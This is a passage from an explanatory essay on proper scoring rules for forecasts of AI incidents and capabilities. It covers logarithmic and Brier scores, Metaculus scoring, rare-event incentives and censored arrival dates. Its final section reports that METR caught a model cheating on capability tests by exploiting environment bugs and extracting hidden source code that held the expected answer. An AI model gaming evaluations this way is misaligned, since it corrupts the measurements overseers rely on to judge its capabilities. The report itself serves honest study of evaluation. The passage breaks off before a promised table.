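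In Bickel's data, the choice between the logarithmic and quadratic rules seldom changed the ranking of students much. Students in a Stanford decision analysis course answered 15 multiple-choice questions by giving a probability for each of four possible answers. Over five years and 1,030 students, the rankings by total logarithmic and total quadratic score had a correlation of 0.991. On single questions, the correlation was sometimes as low as 0.906. In an earlier experiment by Staël von Holstein, 72 people forecast stock prices in ten sessions, and the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.768 to 0.938. The choice of rule therefore matters more when there are few questions to average over.

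Locality is less attractive when the outcomes have an order. Suppose a country has three AI incidents in a year. One forecaster gave 20% to three incidents and 80% to four, and another gave 20% to three and 80% to thirty. Both receive the same logarithmic score, although only the first had a sensible idea of the scale of the problem. As Gneiting and Raftery report, atmospheric scientists have disputed the case for locality and proposed rules that give credit for near misses.

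### Scoring a chain of steps

Analysts often break a risk into a pathway, in which each step has a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. The 3% forecast of a confirmed AI incident might come from such a pathway. Suppose the incident is again a power cut and, for simplicity, that at most one large power cut occurs in the year. The expert sees a 50% chance of a power cut that affects more than a million people. If one occurs, the expert sees a 20% chance that an AI system was controlling part of the grid. If one was, the expert sees a 30% chance that investigators publicly trace the power cut to the AI system's actions by the end of the year. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3%.

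The organiser can score each step that the world reaches and ignore the rest.

| How the year ends | Overall probability | Penalty at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large power cut | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Power cut, no AI system in control | 40% | 0.693 + 0.223 | 0.916 |
| AI system in control, power cut not traced to it | 7% | 0.693 + 1.609 + 0.357 | 2.659 |
| Power cut traced to the AI system | 3% | 0.693 + 1.609 + 1.204 | 3.507 |

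In each row, the total equals the penalty for a single forecast over the four possible endings. An expert's total is therefore the same whether the organiser asks one question with four answers or three questions in sequence, and the expert can't gain from having the pathway split into more or fewer steps. The separate penalties also show where an expert went wrong. An expert who was right about power cuts but gave too low a probability to investigators finding the cause will have a large penalty only at the last step.

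Brier penalties don't combine this way. Suppose a colleague puts the three steps at 10%, 50% and 60%, which also multiply to 3%, and all three steps happen. Both experts have a total logarithmic penalty of 3.507, but the Brier penalties for the three steps add up to 1.38 for the original expert and 1.22 for the colleague.

Multiplying the probabilities given to the 50 outcomes produced the probability of the whole record because the events were independent. If one incident makes another more likely, the product of forecasts made at the start of the year is no longer the expert's probability for the combined outcome. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1984 result by Dawid that covers such cases. If the expert states each probability after seeing the earlier outcomes, the product is again the probability of the full sequence, however strongly the events depend on one another.

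The economist Robin Hanson also found a reason to prefer logarithmic rules in conditional forecasts. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), he considers markets in which a scoring rule determines what traders gain or lose by changing the current forecast. Suppose a trader knows about accident investigations, but not about how often power cuts happen or how many grids use AI, and bets that the 30% in the last step is too low. Hanson shows that only logarithmic rules leave the probability of the earlier steps unchanged after such a bet.

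### Is unlimited loss reasonable?

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, preferred the Brier score for comparing how well competing theories predict experimental results. He showed that it is the only rule, apart from changes of scale, with four desirable properties. One of them, as Bickel explains, is *neutrality*, which extends Savage's symmetry between belief and report to questions with more than two outcomes. Under a neutral rule, an error adds the same expected penalty if the true and reported probabilities are swapped. The logarithmic score is not neutral. Saying 0.1% when the truth is 2% adds 0.041 to the expected penalty, while saying 2% when the truth is 0.1% adds only 0.016. Neutrality makes sense when comparing two theories, but a regulator who fears overlooked risks more than false alarms may well prefer the logarithmic score's heavier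 penalty for understating a small risk.

Selten's better-known complaint is that the logarithmic score is *hypersensitive*, meaning that two forecasts can be arbitrarily close in ordinary distance and still differ by an arbitrarily large amount in expected penalty. The expected penalty is infinite when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that is merely very improbable, which Selten wrote is "an unforgivable sin" under the logarithmic rule. He also thought it unreasonable for a comparison of theories to depend on whether one of them put an event at 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁰, since there is rarely a good theoretical reason to choose one figure over the other.

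McCutcheon replies that only a forecast of zero can bring an infinite penalty. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a one-in-a-trillion chance, the penalty is about 27.6, which is less than the total for answering 50% on 40 yes-or-no questions. Someone who gives an event a probability of exactly zero should be willing to stake any sum against it for no gain. Evidence could not change their mind either, because updating multiplies the prior probability by something, and zero times anything is zero. On this view, an infinite penalty is fair when an event declared impossible happens.

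McCutcheon adds that very small probabilities hardly affect the expected penalty if they are even roughly realistic. If the right figure is 10⁻⁵ and a forecaster says 10⁻¹⁰, the expected penalty rises by only about 0.0001. This is correct, but it doesn't fully answer Selten, who was concerned with the penalty when the improbable event does occur. The penalties for the two figures are then 11.5 and 23.0, a difference that can decide a comparison between forecasters. Experts can limit this penalty by allowing for uncertainty in their smallest probabilities. An expert who thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right should report their average, about 5 × 10⁻⁶, for which the penalty is 12.2 if the event happens.

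An infinite penalty is easiest to defend when an expert sincerely claims that an event is impossible. But experts also report zero because they round 0.3% down, or because the form accepts only whole percentages. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved the logarithmic rule unique but had practical doubts about it, and asked how a teacher could give a student a score of minus infinity. Payments raise the same difficulty because they usually cannot go below zero. An infinite penalty also outweighs everything else in a record, so an expert with 199 excellent forecasts and one careless zero for an event that happened would rank below somebody who said 50% to all 200 questions.

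### Metaculus's scores and the limits on forecasts

Most organisers who use the logarithmic score avoid infinite penalties by *clipping*, which means forbidding forecasts beyond set limits or resetting them to the limit. Metaculus accepts probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. Higher is better for both of the main scores it publishes, unlike the penalties used so far.

The *Baseline score* compares a forecast with giving every outcome the same chance. If *P* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, the score on a yes-or-no question is

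Baseline = 100 × (ln *P* − ln 0.5) / ln 2 = 100 × (1 + log₂ *P*).

A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right answer would score 100. Each halving of *P* lowers the score by 100 points. For a question with *N* options, 1/*N* replaces 0.5 in the formula and ln *N* replaces ln 2. On questions about a quantity, the forecaster draws a probability curve over a range of values, and *P* becomes the height of the curve at the true value. The score is then 100 × (ln *P* − ln *b*) / 2, where *b* is the height of a flat curve, between 0.9 and 1 depending on whether the answer may fall outside the range. Metaculus adds a flat layer of height 0.01 to every curve, so *P* is never zero.

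The *Peer score* compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question:

Peer = 100 × (ln *P* − the average of ln *P* among the other forecasters).

The Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. A forecaster's report doesn't affect other people's forecasts, so subtracting their average score leaves the honest report optimal for anyone who wants the highest expected score. The table applies both formulas to the 3% expert and the two colleagues who said 1% and 10%, as if these three were the only forecasters.

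| Forecast | Baseline, no incident | Baseline, incident | Peer, no incident | Peer, incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.6 | −564.4 | 5.8 | −170.1 |
| 3% | 95.6 | −405.9 | 2.7 | −5.3 |
| 10% | 84.8 | −232.2 | −8.5 | 175.3 |

The limits on forecasts keep Baseline scores on yes-or-no questions between −897 and +99.9. Metaculus gives −996 and +996 as the extremes for Peer scores, but these figures correspond to base-2 logarithms. Its published formula uses the natural logarithm, which gives extremes of −691 and +691.

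Forecasters can change their minds while a question is open, so Metaculus averages each score over the question's lifetime. A forecast stands until the forecaster replaces it. Time before the first forecast counts as zero, as does any time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date. Metaculus explains the rule for early resolution with the example of a worker who has a 20% chance of losing their job at a review this week and otherwise a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% after that. If the average ran only until the question resolved, forecasting 99% this week would raise the expected score from 36 to 68, because only this week's forecast would count if the worker were dismissed at the review. When the rest of the year counts as zero, the honest strategy has an expected score of 56 and the exaggerated one 48.

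Clipping prevents experts from truthfully reporting beliefs beyond the limits. An expert who believes the probability of an incident is 0.02% gets the best expected score by reporting 0.1%, the closest number allowed. So does an expert who believes it is one in a million, and nobody reading the forecasts can tell the two apart. An organiser could instead let experts write any number and score everything below 0.1% as if it were 0.1%. The first expert could then write 0.02% but would get the same score for writing 0%, so the rule would remain proper but no longer be strictly proper in that range.

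Clipping forecasts at a minimum such as 0.1% hides differences between smaller probabilities. This is harmless for most questions, but it matters when the potential damage is so large that decisions depend on very small probabilities. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $5 billion loss is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 0.02%. A clipped forecast of 0.1% can't show whether to take it, because the expert may believe the probability is 0.1% or far below 0.02%. Adding up clipped forecasts is also misleading. If a panel believes that each of 1,000 possible incidents has a 0.02% chance but must report 0.1% for each, its reports add up to one expected incident instead of 0.2.

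An organiser with questions like these can set wider limits without raising the maximum penalty much. Each tenfold cut in the lower limit adds 2.3 to that penalty. A lower limit of 0.001% would let the panel report its real beliefs and would raise the maximum penalty from 6.9 to 11.5.

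## Scoring forecasts of rare incidents

Wider limits let experts report very small probabilities, but experts also need a reason to choose carefully among them. The expert in the earlier example, who believes a risk is 1% but reports 0.1%, adds 0.000081 to the expected Brier penalty and about 0.014 to the expected logarithmic penalty. If both rules are scaled so that penalties run from zero to $1,000, with the logarithmic rule clipped at 0.1%, the false report costs the expert an average of 8 cents under the Brier score and about $2 under the logarithmic score.

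Even 8 cents should be enough to get an honest report from an expert who has a firm belief and no reason to misstate it. But neither rule pays for much research. Suppose another expert thinks the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%, and would therefore report 0.55%. Learning which is right would save this expert an average of 2 cents under the Brier score and 31 cents under the logarithmic score.

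Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, compared the Brier and logarithmic scores for an event with a true probability of 0.1%. They chose that figure because it was close to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck in 2009. The Brier score depends on absolute differences between probabilities, so a forecast of 0% has a better expected score than any forecast above 0.2%. The logarithmic score depends on relative differences and gives a forecast of 0% an infinite expected penalty. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may be the right choice for alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths.

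### How slowly evidence accumulates

The figure of 0.014 also measures how quickly a record of outcomes can separate the two forecasts. If 1% is right, each question adds an average of 0.014 to the logarithm of the Bayes factor in favour of 1% over 0.1%. For the record to favour the 1% expert by 20 to 1, this logarithm must reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 213 independent questions (dividing the unrounded figures).

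That is only an average. As in the earlier example of 50 events, a single incident can move the odds a long way.

| Incidents in 213 questions | Chance of this if 1% is right | Forecast the record favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.1%, by 6.9 to 1 |
| 1 | 25% | 1%, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 27% | 1%, by 15 to 1 |
| 3 or more | 36% | 1%, by at least 150 to 1 |

After 213 questions, there is only a 36% chance that the record favours the right expert by 20 to 1. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 430 questions. If no incidents happen, the record favours the 0.1% expert by 20 to 1 after 331 questions.

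A better scoring rule wouldn't help much. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) cite a theorem by Neyman and Pearson that when one of two forecasts is exactly right, no test identifies which one better than a test based on the ratio of their likelihoods. Comparing total logarithmic scores is almost the same test. In their simulations, tests based on scores that emphasised extreme outcomes generally did no better than those based on ordinary scores.

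Serafini and colleagues recommend allowing a third verdict when comparing two forecasts, that the data can't show which is better. In one of their examples, one forecast gives each of 10,000 map cells a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and the other gives each cell a third of that chance. Using confidence intervals for the difference in scores, they prefer the first forecast if more than 12 cells have an earthquake, the second if fewer than two do, and neither if the number is in between. If 0.1% is exactly right and the cells are independent, the first forecast has only about a 21% chance of being preferred.

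These calculations assume that the events are independent. Suppose 210 hospitals use AI systems to set drug doses, bought from 21 suppliers with ten customers each. If a fault in a supplier's system always causes incidents at all ten of its customers, 210 questions provide only 21 independent observations. An observer who ignored this would count one fault as ten independent incidents, and would multiply the odds in favour of 1% over 0.1% by ten billion instead of ten. Most shared causes have weaker effects than this, but they still make a list of questions less informative than the same number of independent questions.

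### The forecaster's dilemma

The public notices forecasts mainly after a disaster. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court in 2012 convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, already reduced to two years. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, by contrast, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it.

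Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened rewards them for always predicting disaster. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. Suppose there are 100 possible AI incidents, each with a 3% chance of happening, and three of them happen. An expert who said 3% every time has a total logarithmic penalty of 13.5, while an alarmist who said 50% every time has 69.3. If a journalist scores only the three incidents that happened, the expert's penalty is 10.5 and the alarmist's is 2.1.

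Ignoring outcomes without an incident is an extreme case of weighting penalties by outcome, because it gives those outcomes a weight of zero. In the earlier example, an agency counted incidents ten times as heavily, which raised the best report from 3% to 24%. With a weight of zero on outcomes without an incident, the best report rises to 100% for any expert who thinks an incident is possible.

The same thing happens with forecasts of quantities. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 values from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One forecaster sees a signal that explains a third of the variance and uses it correctly. Another ignores the signal and always forecasts the overall bell curve. An "extremist" sees the signal but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives each forecaster's average logarithmic penalty, calculated from the height of the forecast probability curve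 at the actual value rather than from a probability.

| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes only | All cases, with emphasis on the highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the signal correctly | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Ignores the signal | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

In Lerch and colleagues' comparison, the extremist forecaster scores by far the worst overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. This reversal depends on the outcomes being hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the signal strong enough, the correct forecaster scored best even on the extreme outcomes. Rare AI incidents are probably hard to predict too, since nobody has a strong signal of when one will occur.

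The last column of the table shows a proper way to emphasise extremes. If the outcome is among the highest 5%, the forecaster receives the usual logarithmic penalty. Otherwise, the penalty depends only on the total probability the forecaster gave to outcomes outside that range. The extremist is therefore penalised for false alarms, but no forecaster is penalised for how they divide probability among ordinary outcomes. A yes-or-no question has no such division, so this method is the ordinary logarithmic score applied to every question.

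The organiser should therefore fix the list of questions in advance and score all of them, including those about incidents that did not happen. Every expert should answer the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of cases reflect the difficulty of the cases as well as the skill of the forecasters.

To check calibration, Tichy (2023) recommends in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* grouping cases by what the forecaster said, as Brier did with his rain forecasts, instead of by what happened. In Tichy's example, a supermarket looks up its forecasts for all the items that sold no units on a given day. Every forecast was too high, but this doesn't show that the forecasts were biased, because a forecast of average sales can't be negative and is almost always above zero.

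### Rules tailored to low probabilities

A fixed list removes the reward for exaggerating risks but does not strengthen the incentives at low probabilities. Scoring experts relative to a baseline, such as the historical frequency of incidents, can reward misreporting. The approach is common because an expert can get a good Brier score by saying 0% when almost nothing happens. Seismologists used a *parimutuel gambling score*, which pools stakes from the forecast and a reference model and divides them according to the probability each gave to the outcome. Serafini and colleagues show that if the true probability is 0.1% and the reference model says 0.4%, the forecast with the highest expected reward is 0%.

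A scoring rule can include a baseline probability and remain proper if the baseline enters through the curve that defines the rule. Gneiting and Raftery report that Robert Winkler argued for asymmetric rules, especially where forecasters had been using skill scores. One such rule subtracts the baseline's Brier penalty from the expert's. It divides the difference by the square of the baseline probability if the forecast is below the baseline, and by the square of one minus the baseline if it is above. An expert who repeats the baseline always scores zero. With a baseline of 1%, decision thresholds below 1% get nearly 10,000 times the weight of those above it. The rule is strictly proper because every threshold has some weight.

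The table gives the expected cost of two false reports when each rule's penalties span $1,000.

| Rule | Believes 1%, says 0.1% | Believes 50%, says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | $0.08 | $10.00 |
| Logarithmic, clipped at 0.1% | $2.04 | $2.95 |
| Asymmetric, with a 1% baseline | $4.05 | $0.05 |
| Single threshold just above 0.1% | $9.01 | $0 |

Under one threshold rule, an expert who reports a probability below the threshold pays $1,000 if there is an incident, and an expert who reports one above it pays about $1 if there isn't. An expert who believes the probability is 1% therefore expects to pay $10 for reporting 0.1% and 99 cents for reporting 1%. No proper rule whose penalties span a range of $1,000 can make this difference of about $9 larger. Incentives to report the probabilities of rare events truthfully are weak mainly because the large penalty is so rarely due, and the only way to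 make them much stronger is to increase the penalties.

The choice of rule also affects how much work experts do before they answer. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) models an expert who must predict whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow and can pay a fixed cost for each practice flip today. He derives an index of the forecast's expected error under each proper rule and finds the rule that minimizes it.

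Tests of an AI system work much like coin flips. Suppose each test costs a hundredth of a cent, penalties again run to $1,000, and the expert pays for tests only while they lower the expected total cost. If the system fails 1% of the time, the expert will run about 315 tests under the Brier score and 850 under the clipped logarithmic score. If it fails half the time, the expert will run about 1,580 and 850. The logarithmic score therefore encourages the same number of tests whatever the failure rate, while the Brier score encourages fewer tests of safer systems. Neyman's optimal rule isn't designed for rare events, because he considers only rules that treat "yes" and "no" symmetrically. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) studies the same problem with a limit on payments and finds that standard rules such as the quadratic rule can be very far from optimal at rewarding effort.

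### Counting lesser incidents

Asking about a more frequent event is often better. Suppose both experts agree that one in 300 lesser AI incidents, such as brief service failures, becomes severe. The expert who gives a severe incident a 1% chance then expects about three lesser incidents in the year, and the expert who says 0.1% expects about 0.3. Assume that lesser incidents occur independently and that the first expert is right. If both experts give a probability for each possible number of lesser incidents, their logarithmic scores on this one question will differ by 4.2 on average. That corresponds to odds of 67 to 1, stronger evidence than 213 questions about severe incidents would provide on average.

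Counting lesser incidents helps only if the experts disagree about how often they happen. If two experts both expect three, but one thinks that one in 300 becomes severe and the other thinks one in 3,000, the count can't show which of them is right. The organiser should therefore ask for the escalation rate separately, and may need to look for intermediate stages that occur often enough to score. One fault can produce a cluster of lesser incidents, so experts should spread their probabilities over a wider range of counts. The count also has to include incidents that companies disclose late.

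### Experts who can give only a range

Some experts will say that the chance of an incident is between 1% and 10% and that they can't justify a more precise figure. If an expert considers both ends equally plausible, the average of 5.5% is a reasonable forecast. But some experts would reject even that figure, and a single number doesn't show how little they know.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, ask whether a scoring rule can reward a forecaster for truthfully reporting a range of probabilities. They call a rule proper if the truthful range scores at least as well as any other report at every probability inside it. They prove that no strictly proper rule exists and that any proper rule gives every report the same score. Similar results had appeared in several earlier papers.

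The curve of honest expected penalties shows why this happens on yes-or-no questions. Any report, including a range, has one penalty for "yes" and one for "no", so its expected penalty is a straight line when plotted against the probability of "yes". An expert whose honest range is 1% to 10% must not do better at a probability of 3% by reporting exactly 3%, and an expert who believes exactly 3% must not do better by reporting the range. The two reports must therefore have the same expected penalty at 3%. The same argument applies to every other probability from 1% to 10%, so the curve is straight over that range. An expert might also honestly report a range of 0% to 100%, so the entire curve must be straight and every report must have the same penalties.

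Singh and colleagues try to solve this problem by involving the decision-maker who will use the forecast. The decision-maker announces in advance how they will turn a range into a decision, for instance by averaging the ends or preparing for the worst case, and gives the expert a share of the resulting benefit. A truthful range is then one of the expert's best reports, but others are equally good. If the decision-maker averages the ends, 1% to 10% leads to the same decision as 2% to 9% or a single estimate of 5.5%. Some untruthful reports also do as well as truthful ones under any other announced method that respects unanimity, meaning that it ranks one action above another whenever that action is better under every probability in the range.

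Their solution is to choose the method at random after the expert has reported. In a simple version with the Brier score, the organiser draws a random point between the two reported ends and scores the forecast at that point. For the range from 1% to 10%, a point a third of the way up is 4%. The expert knows only that any point could be drawn. If the expert would treat 4% as their belief when that point is drawn, and would do the same for every other point, they minimise their expected penalty only by reporting both ends truthfully.

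This result depends on experts letting the organiser's draw settle their own uncertainty. An expert who privately settles on 5.5% does best by reporting 5.5% for both ends, however the organiser draws the point. The incentive to report the true range is also small. With penalties up to $1,000, an expert who accepts the draw but reports 5.5% instead of the range from 1% to 10% loses an average of 68 cents, and one who reports 2% to 10% loses about 3 cents.

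## Scoring forecasts of capability levels and arrival dates

An expert forecasting how capable AI models will be, or when they will reach some level, needs to give several quantiles or a whole probability curve. One widely used measure is the *50% time horizon* published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. Suppose an expert forecasts the time horizon of a model that METR hasn't tested yet, and gives quartiles (the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles) of 8, 16 and 30 hours.

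### Scoring a quantile

The *quantile score*, also called pinball loss, charges for the distance between the stated quantile and the outcome, at a different rate on each side. If the expert states *r* as the quantile at level α and the outcome is *x*, the penalty is

α × (*x* − *r*) if *x* is at least *r*, and (1 − α) × (*r* − *x*) if *x* is below *r*.

For the 25th percentile, each hour of underestimate costs 0.25 and each hour of overestimate costs 0.75. To see why this rewards the honest answer, consider an expert who is thinking of raising *r* slightly. If the outcome turns out to be below *r*, the change costs 0.75 per hour, and if it turns out to be above, the change saves 0.25 per hour. An expert who sees only a 10% chance of an outcome below *r* expects to lose 0.075 and save 0.225, so *r* is too low. At a 40% chance the figures are 0.30 and 0.15, so *r* is too high. The loss and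 the saving balance when

0.75 × P(outcome below *r*) = 0.25 × P(outcome above *r*),

which requires a 25% chance of an outcome below *r*. For the 75th percentile the two rates swap places, and for the median they are equal. If METR's result is 20 hours, the expert's three penalties are 3, 2 and 2.5, for a total of 7.5.

Hours may be the wrong unit for a quantity that grows by doubling. A forecast of 100 hours when the outcome is 110 receives the same penalty as a forecast of 2 hours when the outcome is 12. Gneiting and Raftery show that the quantile score remains proper when the organiser applies any increasing function to both the forecast and the outcome. For example, taking logarithms to base 2 measures errors in doublings. The expert's honest quartiles stay the same because the logarithm preserves the order of the possible outcomes.

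The same method scores intervals. For an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the *interval score* is its width plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The multiplier is 4 for a 50% interval and 20 for a 90% interval. Checking only that intervals contain the outcome often enough and are narrow on average can favour a worse method. In Gneiting and Raftery's simulation of 100,000 forecasts, 95% intervals from three methods all contained the outcome about 95% of the time. One method had the narrowest intervals on average, 3.79 wide against 4.00 for the correct intervals, because it shrank them to a single point when uncertainty was greatest. Its average interval score was worse, at 10.64 against 9.55.

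### Scoring a whole curve

Some experts can draw a full probability curve. At any threshold, such as 10 hours, the curve gives a probability that the outcome will be at or below it. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, takes the Brier penalty for each of these yes-or-no forecasts and adds them up over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(*y*) − 1{*y* ≥ *x*})² d*y*,

where F(*y*) is the expert's probability of an outcome at or below *y*, and the second term is 1 for thresholds at or above the actual outcome *x* and 0 for the rest. Averaging the quantile score over all levels and doubling it gives the same number. The CRPS has the same unit as the quantity, and for an expert who names one value with certainty it equals the absolute error.

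The *logarithmic density score* is −ln *f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the height of the expert's curve at the outcome. It is local, so it gives no credit for near misses. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation for the forecasting software package scoringrules, describes rules like the CRPS as distance-sensitive. In the earlier example of a country with three AI incidents, two forecasters each gave 20% to three incidents, but one put the other 80% on four and the other put it on thirty. Their logarithmic penalties were the same, but their CRPS penalties were 0.64 for the first forecaster and 17.28 for the second.

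The two rules differ most when the outcome is far out in the tail. Suppose two experts forecast a capability index, and both give a median of 150 and quartiles of 143.3 and 156.7. One uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and the other uses a *t*-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails.

| Outcome | CRPS, bell curve | CRPS, heavy tails | Logarithmic, bell curve | Logarithmic, heavy tails |
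|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 170 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 200 | 44.4 | 42.2 | 15.7 | 7.6 |
| 250 | 94.4 | 91.5 | 53.2 | 9.6 |

Under the CRPS, both experts' penalties rise by roughly one point for each extra point between the forecast and the outcome, and heavy tails hardly reduce them. The logarithmic penalty depends on how much probability the expert gave to outcomes that far away. It grows with the square of the distance for the bell curve, but only with the logarithm of the distance for the heavy-tailed curve. A quantile score on the three quartiles couldn't separate the two experts at all. An organiser who wants to know whether experts have allowed for extreme outcomes should therefore use the logarithmic density score, or ask for more extreme quantiles such as the 1st and 99th percentiles.

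This sensitivity means that a few extreme cases can dominate the result. Gneiting and Raftery compared 16,015 observations of air pressure with computer forecasts whose errors were about 1.55 times as large as their spread implied. They then calculated how much to widen the forecasts to get the best score. The best factor was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the logarithmic score, which gave the larger factor because some forecasts had almost no spread and were wrong. Under an improper rule that scores a forecast by the height of its probability curve at the outcome, the best factor was 0.05, which amounts to claiming near certainty.

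The logarithmic density score also needs care when the quantity can take only certain values, such as the number of puzzles a model solves. An expert can get an extremely low penalty by putting very narrow, very high spikes on those values. According to Gneiting and Raftery, this problem came up in a forecasting challenge in 2005. Scoring the probability of each possible value, instead of the height of a curve, removes the problem.

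### Asking for the mean or the median

Organisers often ask for a single "best estimate". Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that organisers who do this must tell the forecaster either how they will score the answer or which feature of the probability distribution they want, such as the mean or a quantile.

Under squared error, the expected penalty for reporting *r* is the variance of the expert's distribution plus (*r* − mean)², so the best report is the mean. Absolute error is twice the quantile score at the 50% level, so the best report is the median. The mean and median of a capability forecast can differ widely. For example, if an expert gives a 40% chance to a time horizon of 10 hours, 35% to 20 hours and 25% to 100 hours, the median is 20 hours and the mean is 36 hours.

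| Report | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours (median) | 24 | 1,640 |
| 36 hours (mean) | 32 | 1,384 |

If the organiser doesn't say which scoring rule applies, two experts who agree completely may report different numbers, such as 20 and 36. A mismatch between the rule and the reported number can also distort comparisons of forecasters. In simulations of forecasts about when an event will happen, *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) found that absolute error gave a misleading ranking when applied to the forecasters' means, but the correct ranking when applied to their medians.

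The mean arrival date may not exist, because an expert who sees a 1% chance that an event will never happen has an infinite expected waiting time. Quantiles avoid this problem, provided the organiser makes clear whether they are conditional on the event happening. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that asked first for the probability that, before 2100, most of its panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and then for the year if that happens. The median expert gave 80% to the first question. On the second, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A single expert who gave all of these answers would have unconditional probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60% for those years, so the expert's unconditional median would fall between 2050 and 2065 rather than in 2050.

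### Events that haven't happened yet

If the organiser scores forecasts of an arrival date at the end of 2030 and the event hasn't happened, all anyone knows is that the date is later than 2030. Statisticians call this *right-censoring* and routinely deal with it in medical studies that end while some patients are still alive.

The logarithmic score adapts easily. If the event happened before the scoring date, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the height of the expert's curve at the date of the event. If it didn't, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the total probability the expert gave to dates after the scoring date. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this rule is proper and shows that several popular alternatives are not, including common adaptations of the CRPS and the Brier score. Jonkers (2026), in *Proper Scoring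 Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, shows how to build proper versions of these by applying the cut-off to both the forecast and the outcome, then using an ordinary proper rule. With a fixed scoring date of 2030, this means treating every later date as "after 2030" in both.

The method assumes that, given what the forecaster was told, when observation stops is unrelated to when the event would happen. Stopping on a date fixed in advance satisfies this assumption. The assumption could fail if the organiser relies on a company's incident reports and the company stops publishing them because it expects an incident.

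Leaving out unresolved questions rewards experts who expect events to happen soon. Suppose 1,000 events each have a 10% chance of happening in any year if they haven't happened already. One expert forecasts 10% a year and another forecasts 30%. After three years, about 271 events have happened and 729 have not. The table gives each expert's average logarithmic penalty for forecasting the year of arrival, with "later than three years" as a fourth possible answer.

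| Questions scored | Expert who says 10% a year | Expert who says 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved only | 2.40 | 1.54 |
| All | 0.88 | 1.20 |

The expert with the correct forecasts loses badly on the resolved questions because only events that happened early have resolved. Scoring only these questions gives later outcomes a weight of zero, just as journalists give zero weight to some outcomes when they judge forecasters only on disasters. Anyone who knew the rule in advance would put no probability on dates after the third year.

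*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) names this effect and finds it in Metaculus forecasts. The bias also affects yes-or-no questions. "Will this happen by 2035?" can resolve as "yes" at any time, but as "no" only in 2035, so a data set collected in 2028 contains only the "yes" answers. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) excluded 35 events from the Metaculus data for this reason. It also warns against grouping forecasts by how long the event took to happen, since the group with short waits will contain many events that came sooner than anyone had good reason to expect. An analyst can avoid the bias by including a question only once its original deadline has passed, whichever way it resolved.

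An organiser can get the same protection by asking for the probability that the event happens by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and so on. Each question resolves on its own date whether or not the event has happened. The sum of the Brier penalties is a version of the CRPS with one threshold a year, and the expert has no reason to favour early dates. In the example above, the correct forecasts for the first three years are 10%, 19% and 27.1%, with an expected total penalty of 0.44. The other expert's forecasts are 30%, 51% and 65.7%, with an expected total penalty of 0.73.

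These questions are closely linked, because an event in 2027 makes the answer "yes" for every later date. Ten of them therefore provide one observation, not ten independent tests. With the logarithmic score, it is neater to ask for the probability that the event will happen in each year if it hasn't happened before. The penalties for these steps add up to the penalty for a single forecast of the date, as with the pathway to a power cut. Neither method reveals what experts believe about dates after the last one asked about, so an expert who expects the event in 2050 and one who expects it in 2090 may look the same for years.

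### When the outcome depends on how it is measured

To score a capability forecast, someone must also produce the number that resolves it. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

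METR's standard method counts these attempts as failures. This gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The table shows what each would mean for the expert with quartiles of 8, 16 and 30 hours, and for a second expert with quartiles of 40, 80 and 200 hours.

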